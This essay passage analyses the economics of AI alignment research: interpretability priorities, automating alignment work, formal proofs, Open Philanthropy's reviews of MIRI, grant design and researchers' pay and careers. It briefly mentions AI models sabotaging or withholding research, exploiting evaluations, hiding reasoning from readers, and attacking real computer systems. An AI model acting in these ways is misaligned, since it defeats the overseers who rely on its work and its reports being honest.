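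Lindsey mostly argues that the work is needed. Anthropic has to catch misbehavior during training and use, and to investigate incidents such as its models' attacks on real computer systems. Models are also doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Measurability isn't one of these reasons, though a shorter horizon does let a manager find out sooner whether a project has worked. DeepMind's change is better evidence that measurability shapes research, because the team gives measurability as a central reason for the change.

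The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when a field pursues both understanding and measurable results, the measurable results crowd out understanding. It cites tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The text may describe thoughts the model didn't have, and users can't trace which part of the activity produced it.

There are also new reasons to think the more ambitious goal is within reach. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing in that model to ordinary design flaws and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100%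 were after later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, found that neurons have short descriptions and behave predictably. The study tested the descriptions partly by using them to predict when a neuron would fire, which is close to what DeepMind means by a proxy task about understanding. An ambitious project can therefore have measurable steps. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, but if he is right, two of the largest interpretability teams moved away from pursuing full understanding just as it was becoming more feasible.

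### Which research is easiest to hand to AI

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can most safely give AI the research they are best able to evaluate. To get good work from an AI, they have to tell good work from bad, whether they are training the system or choosing among its results. Carlsmith thinks this is easiest when the aim is to raise a single number. It is harder in what he calls normal science, where people have to judge experiments, predictions and mathematical arguments, but they have a good record of doing so. He is least confident about conceptual research, which neither experiments nor formal methods can settle, so people have to rely on "just thinking about it". His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people have found it much harder to agree or make clear progress.

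He thinks much empirical alignment work resembles normal science, so he expects AI to be able to take it over before conceptual work. The automated researchers could then help with the rest, for instance by running experiments on whether an AI that behaves well on work people can check also behaves well on work they can't. He treats AI that deliberately sabotages or withholds research as a separate, more serious problem that would require stricter evaluation.

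Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science, so he doesn't treat all theory as hard to evaluate. A proposed solution to an open problem in complexity theory is comparatively easy to evaluate, while a choice between two definitions of a goal is not. General relativity, one of Soares's examples of serial work, also falls outside Carlsmith's conceptual category, because astronomers could test its predictions. A theory can therefore be hard to divide among several people but easy to evaluate once it is finished.

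Experiments need conceptual judgment too. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% looked like an ordinary result until someone asked what the test was measuring. If an AI reviewer points out a flaw of this kind, people can investigate it, as Lindsey's team did, but if it finds nothing wrong, they can't easily tell whether it has missed something. Based on their experience with their agents, Wen and colleagues think the main constraint on alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that AI can improve on without exploiting.

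### Proofs that a computer has checked

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems and write the proofs in Lean, the program that checked the results of the Equational Theories Project. This removes much of the work of reading a proof. If a proof runs to 5,000 lines, and the theorem and the definitions it uses take up 50, a specialist only has to read those 50 lines once Lean has accepted the proof. A manager who understands none of the mathematics can still see that the proof is correct.

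Lean can't check whether the 50 lines describe anything worth knowing. In the earlier search for good probabilities for unproved statements, one requirement was impossible to meet because of a sentence that refers to its own probability. If nobody had noticed, Lean would have accepted a proof that every reasoner meeting the requirement gives a far-off digit of pi a one-in-ten chance of being 7, as well as a proof that every such reasoner gives it a nine-in-ten chance. Both theorems are true because no such reasoner exists.

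Before anyone builds on a definition, the lead can ask an AI for an example that satisfies it, a proof that nothing does, or a case it wrongly includes, like the river that counted as having a goal. AI also makes theory easier to divide among researchers, because changing a definition sets colleagues back much less if an AI can redo their proofs in a day.

A lead can learn less about a theorist from a correct proof now that AI can prove some statements easily. Counting theorems also encourages people to choose those statements, an example of the incentive problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. To judge the theorist, the lead has to look at which questions and definitions they chose. There are few such choices, and assessing them still takes an expert.

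Sometimes an experiment can show whether a theorem is relevant. Lean could check the formula for the gain from training, but not how close real methods come to the theoretical optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* tested how close they come by comparing several methods with the predicted best trade-off between reward and divergence. One very simple method, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to that trade-off. A theorist who proposes a definition of a goal would first have to work out what an experiment should measure.

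## Persuading a funder, and deciding as one

A research lead follows a project week by week, but a funder usually has to decide from a few pages before the work starts. The funder wants to know whether the question is relevant to AI safety, whether the applicants' work is good, whether they can carry out this plan, and what more money would buy.

The UK's AISI wrote down its version of these questions for the Alignment Project, a grant program it launched in July 2025. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers judge whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. In the first stage, applicants have 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget.

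Suppose two groups apply to a funder like this. One wants to test remedies for sycophancy, and the other wants to define what it means for a system to have a goal.

| The funder's question | Sycophancy group | Goal group |
|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant? | Models flatter their users today | A definition might help people recognise dangerous AI, if someone finds a way to apply it |
| Is the work good? | Earlier scores that others have reproduced | Earlier definitions that a few specialists can judge |
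| Can this team do it? | Ten weeks per remedy, from a known baseline | Nobody can say how long it will take |
| What will more money buy? | More models, more remedies, an engineer | Another theorist, if the group can find one |

The sycophancy group's answer on relevance is less secure than it looks, because a remedy that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones. But the goal group has much weaker answers on quality, feasibility and the use of extra money. A complexity theorist with an open problem to work on would do better than the goal group.

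AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, and they have to report on milestones to be paid. The sycophancy group can promise four rates by week 4. If the goal group promises a definition by month 3, someone may refute it in month 4. The group could promise a survey of earlier definitions instead, but then its payments would depend on the easiest part of the work.

### Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI

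In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. The grant would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy explained its decision at some length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess.

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, to see what an additional hire might contribute. Four of the results, including the then unpublished *Logical Induction*, were about probabilities for unproved statements. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about systems that reason reliably about computations like their own.

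Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. By its paper-by-paper account, they supplied seven reviews, two for each of three papers and one for Fallenstein and Kumar's, which few people had the background to evaluate. No outsider reviewed *Logical Induction*, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, reviewed it after MIRI presented it to them.

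Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safe AI. Finally, the four advisors met for a day with Dewey and the two other Open Philanthropy staff responsible for the decision.

Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception, and its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. After talking to the advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would produce substantially more.

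They also generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which looks much more likely now than it did then. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm was weak evidence of a lack of progress. Suppose Open Philanthropy initially put the probability of no substantial progress at 50%. If reviewers are unimpressed 90% of the time when there is no such progress and 80% of the time when there is, their verdict raises that probability to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If substantial progress would have impressed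 them half the time, the probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%.

A group that had made no progress would have had the same reason to make this prediction. Accepting the prediction weakens the evidence against the work but adds none in its favor, so it gives a funder no reason to pay. Open Philanthropy didn't see a compelling alternative to the reviews, other than the long conversations it was already having with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers.

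### What the review cost

Open Philanthropy reported how long Dewey's study and the meeting took, but not how long the other work took. The estimate below assumes that each review took ten hours, that the grant's main investigator spent another 60 hours, and that MIRI's staff spent 100 hours answering questions.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Dewey's study of the agenda | 100 |
| Ten reviews by advisors and staff | 100 |
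| Seven outside reviews | 70 |
| Seven people at an eight-hour meeting | 56 |
| The main investigator's other work | 60 |
| MIRI's staff | 100 |
| Total | 486 |

At $150 an hour, the review cost about $73,000, or 15% of the grant. The share is 10% if the assumed times are double the real ones, and 24% if they are half. The same review would have cost 2.4% of the $3 million that MIRI didn't get, but more than an entire $50,000 grant. A funder therefore can't examine small theory grants this closely unless it already employs someone who knows the subject.

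Funders who can't review proposals in depth may turn down good ones. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the blog's general grants program funded 42 of 654 applicants. It tells the others that many had great ideas, and that the program sometimes refused proposals because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting them.

### Hard to evaluate, or not relevant enough

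Open Philanthropy said it refused MIRI the larger grant because MIRI had made limited progress and its agenda had little potential to reduce risks compared with other research. Open Philanthropy held the second view only tentatively, and some advisors thought versions of the agenda could be valuable. Both reasons are judgments about the research itself, and a funder could make the same judgments about an experiment, so the MIRI review doesn't show that theory lost money because nobody could judge it.

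The difficulty of evaluating MIRI's work helped it in one way, because Open Philanthropy gave uncertainty about its own assessment as a reason to fund MIRI at all. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI for contributions beyond the five results, such as drawing early attention to the problem of aligning AI's values, and for the time its staff had spent on the review.

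In other ways, the difficulty of evaluating its work counted against MIRI. Open Philanthropy expected that to renew the grant after two years, it would need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the work's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. In 2017 it also said it hadn't given more the first time partly because it had trouble judging the technical quality of MIRI's work.

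Doubts about the agenda's relevance to deep learning seem to have been a larger obstacle than the difficulty of judging its theorems. Open Philanthropy would probably not have paid $1.5 million a year for work its advisors thought irrelevant, even if they could have checked every theorem in an hour. It might well have given more if they had thought the agenda crucial but found the theorems hard to judge. The two obstacles are hard to separate completely, though, because people who can't follow a line of research will also struggle to see what it is for.

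### One expert changes the decision

In October 2017, sooner than planned, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the previous grant and close to what Open Philanthropy had earlier refused to give. It explained that it had received a very positive review of *Logical Induction* from a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. Until then, it had found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

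Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in the area, so it was less worried that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. It wouldn't normally have made such a grant based on one review, and it was still skeptical after weighing its advisors' opinions. But it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research might turn out to be extremely valuable.

If reviewers are as hard to impress as MIRI predicted, a good review is stronger evidence than a bad one. With the earlier figures, reviewers are impressed 20% of the time when work has made real progress and 10% of the time when it hasn't, so one impressed reviewer raises the probability of progress from 50% to 67%. But the strength of this evidence also depends on how many reviewers the funder asked. If ten reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of liking work that has made no progress, there is a 65% chance that at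 least one will like it.

*Logical Induction* was also new evidence. It was the only result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016, and MIRI already considered it more impressive than its older work. The change of mind therefore wasn't only a matter of one expert disagreeing with others about the same papers. Even so, there were so few experts that one person's opinion could largely prompt a grant of several million dollars. In a field with dozens of qualified reviewers, one very positive review would usually have mattered much less.

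Open Philanthropy changed how it set the size of a later MIRI grant, $2,652,500 over two years. It aggregated the judgments of a committee, although it saw the arguments for and against much as before. Aggregating makes a decision less sensitive to one person's error, just as eight outputs are a better guide to a researcher than one. It helps less if the committee members all rely on the same expert.

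### What the money buys

MIRI planned to spend most of the 2017 grant on salaries. The year before, its director, Nate Soares, had said that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would spend no additional time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. This is between $176,000 and $308,000 per researcher, including the cost of the other staff. MIRI would have put any further money into prizes for open technical questions.

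An experimental group can usually find a use for more money. The nine AI agents that searched for ways to train a strong model with a weaker model's judgments cost about $18,000 for five days. A group that ran such a search every week would spend $936,000 a year, more than the salaries of four theorists at $200,000 each. The group would also need engineers to keep the system running.

Academic experiments can be much cheaper. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, won an Alignment Project award that pays five researchers to study models' ability to notice that they are being tested, full-time for two years. If the award was within the project's usual limit of £1 million, each person-year cost at most £100,000. AISI can also provide computing separately, so an experimental group can ask for less money.

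A commenter on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* quoted the fund's rule of thumb for new grantees, which was to offer roughly 70% of what they would earn in industry. Under this rule, a theorist with few prospects in industry costs less to fund than an engineer. But theorists who use AI agents to look for proofs now have to pay for computing too.

Low cost helps theory only when money is scarce. Suppose a theory group needs $0.8 million a year and takes 300 hours to evaluate. An experimental group needs $1.8 million a year for four researchers, two engineers and computing, but takes 30 hours to evaluate. The table shows what two funders could do if they supported only one kind of group.

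| Funder's resources | Only theory | Only experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, 3,000 hours | 2 groups | 1 group |
| $20 million, 3,000 hours | 10 groups, $12 million unspent | 11 groups, 2,670 hours unspent |

The small funder gets twice as many groups by choosing theory. If the large funder chooses theory, it runs out of reviewers' time long before it runs out of money, so a manager who has to spend the budget will prefer experiments. But the large funder would do better with a mixture. It could support 16 groups instead of 11 by funding nine theory groups and seven experimental groups, which would cost $19.8 million and take 2,910 hours to evaluate. So if nine good theory groups exist, a shortage of reviewers is a reason to add some expensive experiments, not to give up on theory.

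Funding for AI safety has grown. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the donor adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. If funders' budgets grow faster than their reviewing staff, more of them will face the large funder's problem.

### What funders asked for

The way funders describe what they want can also favor experiments before anyone applies. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million in alignment grants, listed in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. As the title suggests, the call didn't cover theory unrelated to such systems.

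When MATS interviewed people across the field in 2024, funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants. According to yams and colleagues, the funders wanted more proposals within a few promising existing directions, such as the research areas in Open Philanthropy's calls or the agendas of MATS mentors, and were less interested in a large number of speculative new agendas. An experimentalist can usually choose a question within one of these directions, but someone in agent foundations often has to defend a new framework along with the project.

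In early 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in five months. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that it had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, which would make the plan a large increase. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists 21 research areas, marks its favorites and those with a high bar for funding, and advises applicants considering several areas to avoid the high-bar ones. The classification into theory and experiment below is approximate.

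| Kind of work | Areas | Favorites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly experiments | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Could be either or both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly theory or concepts | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two theoretical areas are the study of why trained models generalize as they do, which was marked neither as a favorite nor as having a high bar, and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, which had a high bar. Two other areas could be theoretical or empirical. One is new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, which also had a high bar. The other is methods that use a network's internal structure to estimate how often it will misbehave in rare situations, which was a favorite and is close to what ARC does.

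Open Philanthropy wrote that the list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to rank research by importance. This is fairly direct evidence that a funder's expertise influences what it asks for. Open Philanthropy also thought that many safety techniques for near-human-level AI would fail on much more capable systems, and that fixing this seemed to require fundamental research toward a more principled theory of how AI behaves. So it expected to need theory, though most of the areas it listed were experimental.

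Its high bar for moonshots may have been sensible, since most new agendas fail. But experimental evidence suggests that reviewers mark down novelty in general. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl, 2016) reports on a medical research grant competition in which 142 expert reviewers were each randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals, producing 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, identified by pairs of medical subject terms that earlier publications had not combined.

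The evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. If the same is true in alignment, a funder who finds a specialist in some branch of theory may get a harsher review than a generalist would have given. The MIRI review doesn't fit this pattern, because the advisor with the longest experience of the topics was the most favorable. Boudreau and colleagues also didn't measure what the research eventually achieved, so the novel proposals may have deserved their lower scores.

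### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's grant program is the best evidence that a funder can support theory on a large scale. AISI says it focused on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. AISI's *Our priority research areas* presents these areas as questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Because AISI had broken safety arguments into narrower problems, applicants didn't have to justify a whole approach to alignment.

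UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, or about 13%, and funded 60 of those. The fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million by then, an average of £450,000 per project if the awards used all of it.

AISI's two-stage process saves expert time by reserving close attention for the shortlist. AISI planned to finish the first stage within a week of the deadline. At 20 minutes each, 800 applications would take 267 hours, which is a week of full-time work for nearly seven people. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor, and a panel without the sponsors assessed the result. The sponsors could provide some of the back-and-forth that MIRI thought its reviewers had lacked.

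The program also has advisors who can understand theory. Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, both theoretical computer scientists, endorsed its search for provable guarantees. The other advisors include a psychologist and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the experimental safety group Redwood Research.

Public descriptions of ten awards, from AISI and the recipients' institutions or funders, give some idea of the balance. AISI's announcement describes three and ELLIS describes one. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian awards, each worth $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the other two.

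| Main kind of work | Awards |
|---|---|
| Theory | A mathematical model of how training can produce dangerously misaligned AI; game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents; the economics of incentives and information applied to AI |
| Theory and experiment, or unclear | A training algorithm with more predictable results; statistics for very rare failures; corrective training after deployment; simulated physics data for studying how AI learns; the data needed to reflect people's honest preferences |
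| Building and testing systems | Models' awareness of tests; an AI system designed to be honest about uncertainty and easy to inspect |

These ten awards aren't a random sample, and AISI chose its three to show the range of the portfolio. But even if none of the other 50 awards were theoretical, theory would account for three of the 60, or 5%, compared with 2–3% of full-time equivalents in McAleese's table. Awards and full-time equivalents are different units, but theory's true share of the awards is probably well above 5%, because five of the ten may include theory too.

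Most of the theoretical work uses established disciplines such as game theory, economics and statistics. The model of misalignment by Stanford's Benjamin Van Roy is perhaps closest to agent foundations, but it concerns how a training process goes wrong rather than what an ideal agent is. The Alignment Project therefore shows that a funder with the right experts can attract and select theorists from other fields. It is weaker evidence on whether the same process would work for someone still looking for the right concepts.

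Some AI companies have a reason to fund theory outside their own labs. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the company's $7.5 million contribution by saying that labs like OpenAI are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing. The company wants independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organization's plans, in case today's main methods stop working. On this view, theory is a good use of outside grants because it needs little computing, even if the companies mostly hire experimenters.

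It is unclear how long this funding will last. The British government promised in its February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round would open that summer. But UK AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grant programs. A mathematician who left another subject to work on alignment for a year or two can't count on a second award.

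### Paying for people over several years

Short grants are a particular problem when the first year may produce only refuted definitions. A funder can instead choose a researcher, pay them for several years and let them change direction. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied this approach by comparing 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed as investigators in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

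HHMI appointed people for five years at a time, was lenient at the first review, and let them move to new topics. NIH grants usually lasted three to five years and paid for a defined project. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. If they were taking more risks, one would expect more papers at both extremes.

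HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random, and the adjustments can't fully rule out that it picked people who were already about to do well. It also gave them more money and prestige, as well as more time. Most of the scientists were experimenters, so any benefit of long grants isn't limited to theory. An experimental alignment group might also do better with five years of support, especially if it would otherwise choose measurements it was sure to finish before the next report.

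The case for long grants is even stronger for theory, because a funder learns so little from checking on a theorist after one year. A five-year grant also spreads the cost of a careful review. If it costs $73,000 to evaluate a theorist who needs $200,000 a year, the review adds 37% to a one-year grant but only 7% to a five-year grant. But a bad choice then wastes $1 million instead of $200,000. HHMI could limit that risk by choosing biologists with strong records in an established field. A funder of agent foundations would have far fewer such records, and would again depend on the few people able to judge them.

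## Paying researchers and keeping them

Before accepting a five-year grant, a researcher will want to know what they could earn afterwards if the work fails or the funder loses interest. That depends on whether anyone outside alignment pays for what they have learned.

### General and specific skills

In the early 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive for many employers, from specific training, which does so only for the employer who provides it.

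Suppose a worker produces 100 a year, and training that costs 20 raises this to 130. If the training is general, competitors will offer the worker 130 afterward. The employer who provided it has to match that to keep the worker, and so never recovers the 20. Employers will therefore provide general training only if workers pay for it, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn. If the training is specific, the worker is still worth only 100 elsewhere. The employer can pay 110, which gives the worker a reason to stay, and use the remaining 20 to recover the cost within a year.

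Becker's specific skills are useful to a single firm. Few alignment skills are as narrow as that, but some have very few buyers.

| Skill | Who else pays for it | What the researcher can show them |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | AI companies and much of the software industry | Code, papers, working systems |
| Publishable mathematics | Universities, finance, software companies | Theorems that other specialists can judge |
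| Agent foundations | A few nonprofits and funders | Definitions and essays that few people can judge |

Someone who proves theorems about debate protocols is still a complexity theorist, and a university can assess the proofs without caring about alignment. But knowing why a dozen definitions of a goal failed is useful mainly to a group that is trying to find another definition.

The table ranks skills rather than people, and many researchers in agent foundations can also program, or could publish in probability theory or economics. But they lose time they could have spent on skills that more employers want. One alumnus told MATS that without the program they would probably have practiced coding more, which wouldn't have helped at ARC but might have helped later. Empirical researchers lose some of this time too, but less. Another alumnus thought they might have become a better engineer by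 staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

If Becker is right, people should accept low pay to learn experimental skills, because the skills raise their later wages. The MATS alumni who would have come without a stipend fit his theory, though people who care enough about alignment might attend any training unpaid. A funder who wants more people in agent foundations should expect to pay for nearly all of their training.

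### The decision to enter

Suppose anyone who tries alignment research has a 40% chance of a lasting post worth 100 a year. Someone who doesn't get one can earn 120 elsewhere as an engineer, but only 60 as a specialist in agent foundations. These figures are illustrative. Expected pay is then

engineer: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 120 = 112

specialist: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76.

The post would have to pay 190 for the specialist to expect 112 as well, since 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 60 = 112. Job security alone is not enough, because even a guaranteed post at 100 pays less than 112.

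A specialist offered 190 still has a 60% chance of ending up with 60. For someone to whom every doubling of income matters equally, the post would have to pay about 283 to be as attractive as the engineer's prospects. A funder could instead promise to make up the difference between 60 and 120 if the post doesn't last. This insurance has an expected cost of 0.6 × 60 = 36 per entrant, while raising the salary from 100 to 283 costs 0.4 × 183, or about 73. In practice, the insurance might be a year or two of pay while the researcher retrains.

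By the same figures, theory has the advantage in keeping people. An engineer in an alignment post gains 20 by leaving, whereas a specialist loses 40. Good outside options let an engineer try alignment research at little risk, but the engineer will then do better by leaving unless they value the work more than the pay they give up.

Neel Nanda's early career decisions followed this logic. In Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he recalls that he expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. He decided he was being too risk-averse and spent a year on alignment internships instead. He describes the first, in theory at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as "kind of useless" in its impact. An empirical internship at DeepMind didn't have much impact either, but it showed him a career path where he was learning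 real skills. He then took a job at Anthropic.

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, had worried about whether alignment work was financially responsible and how it would affect his chances of a stable career. A personal grant made those concerns seem minor. Bergal, who funds programs of this kind at Coefficient Giving, chose the people in her post because they now do work she considers important, so their stories are weak evidence about people who tried alignment research and gave up.

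### What other employers pay

The best data on the pay gap cover AI researchers in general. For *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues linked the publications of 42,000 researchers to US payroll records. The earnings below are in 2015 dollars.

| | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Men, average for 2011–2021 | $158,000 | $93,000 |
| Women, average for 2011–2021 | $113,000 | $77,000 |
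| Top 1% in 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 |
| Top 1% in 2021 | $1.94 million | $392,000 |

Average university pay has fallen since 2001, after inflation. Researchers who left academia permanently earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

The earnings data end in 2021, before the success of chatbots increased competition for researchers, so the gap in 2026 may well be larger. Few alignment researchers would have been in the top 1%, so the averages are a better guide to the choice most of them face.

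MATS offered newcomers a stipend of $5,000 a month for its autumn 2026 program, and its January 2027 program pays $6,400. These stipends are $60,000 and $76,800 at an annual rate, and both programs also cover housing, meals and travel. The January program also gives each technical fellow up to $16,000 a month for computing, two and a half times the stipend.

Company pay affects nonprofits even if nobody leaves, because they have to raise salaries to keep their staff. Suppose a nonprofit has $2 million a year for salaries and pays ten people $200,000 each. If companies offer them 63% more, or $326,000, the nonprofit can afford to match that for only six. If it pays 70% of the company rate, the Long-Term Future Fund's rule of thumb for new grantees, it can keep eight.

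Mathematics departments pay much less than AI companies, so a theory group that recruits from them has lower salaries to match. The group loses part of this advantage if it wants theorists whom AI companies would also hire.

Universities partly make up for low pay by letting staff work elsewhere. Akcigit and his colleagues found that a growing share of academic AI researchers' income came from second jobs, and the payroll records they used miss most consulting fees. An alignment group could offer a second job to a mathematician who doesn't want to give up a university post.

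### Where people went

Most alumni of alignment training programs stay in the field, at least at first. In early to mid 2024, 72 alumni of MATS's first four programs answered its survey, a response rate of 46%. 49% of them had a job or internship in alignment, and another 29% did alignment research independently. MATS later reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded a company or organization in the area.

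Staying in the field doesn't always mean having a secure job. MATS found that 61% of participants in its 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But of all participants, 33% were independent researchers, 22% were doing a doctorate and only 6% had joined a technical safety organization. Another 17% hadn't found work. Most participants had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone doing so.

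Independent researchers usually live on grants. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to go back to. These figures don't separate theorists from experimenters, so they can't show whether theorists had more trouble finding work.

The best record of what happens to specialists comes from MIRI (2024), which announced that it would part with its agent foundations team at the end of June. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding, but rejected both. The researchers left because their sponsors had changed their minds about the research, not because another employer had hired them away with better pay.

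One member, Abram Demski, described the aftermath in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had been out of work for over a month and had spent much of his time applying for grants and jobs. Several people had advised him to continue much as before, so he set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level he then offered. At $50 a month each, 200 supporters would provide $120,000 a year.

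Demski also said that MIRI's secretive projects had left him somewhat burned out. Secrecy makes it harder for a specialist to find another job, because even an employer who wanted those skills would have little work to judge them by.

He eventually found an employer for them. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat joined him and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, which focuses on automating alignment research. They plan to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team, partly by using AI to speed up their work. The team intends to recruit more experienced researchers soon and junior ones later.

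Other theorists have moved into different work. Evan Hubinger went from MIRI to leading an experimental team at Anthropic. Paul Christiano left ARC's theoretical research to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Gabriel Wu, who worked with ARC after leading a student safety group at Harvard, now does alignment research at OpenAI. These people are well known or successful, and theorists who left quietly are harder to trace. But these cases show that a background in alignment theory needn't prevent someone from getting a job elsewhere.

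Experimental groups can lose people suddenly too, even when they pay well. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's main alignment team, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that the company had put products ahead of safety. Departing staff also had a financial reason to stay quiet, because OpenAI's agreements put equity they had already earned at risk if they criticized the company. Its executives later said they wouldn't enforce this.

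### Moving into capabilities work

Engineers who enter alignment can use the same skills to leave it for work on making AI more capable. In the 2024 MATS survey, only one of the 72 respondents, or 1.4%, worked on AI capabilities. Two people who replied later also did, which raises the count to three of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers the higher figure misleading because it leaves out other late respondents.

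But most alumni hadn't responded to the main survey, and those who had left alignment may have been less likely to respond. If 10% of the roughly 85 missing alumni worked on capabilities, about 6% of all alumni would have done so.

The label covers different kinds of work. MATS lists one of the three on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described their job as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and the third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

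People can also change subject without changing employer. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the team's seven members to other teams. The team had promoted OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone rather than doing technical alignment research, but managers can reassign technical staff in the same way.

The main reply is that people inside AI companies can do safety work that outsiders can't. Jack Lindsey's team, for instance, needed access to Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity for its tests, and only a model's developer can readily give that access before release. One MATS alumnus, about to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, hoped the work would inform the company's policies on building stronger models. The alumnus also wanted experience and savings, so it's hard to say whether safety or pay drew them to the company.

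Defenders of training programs can also point to how few people work on safety. Suppose a program moves 80 people into safety research and 10 into capabilities. If 600 people already work on safety and 20,000 on capabilities, safety research grows by 13% and capabilities research by 0.05%.

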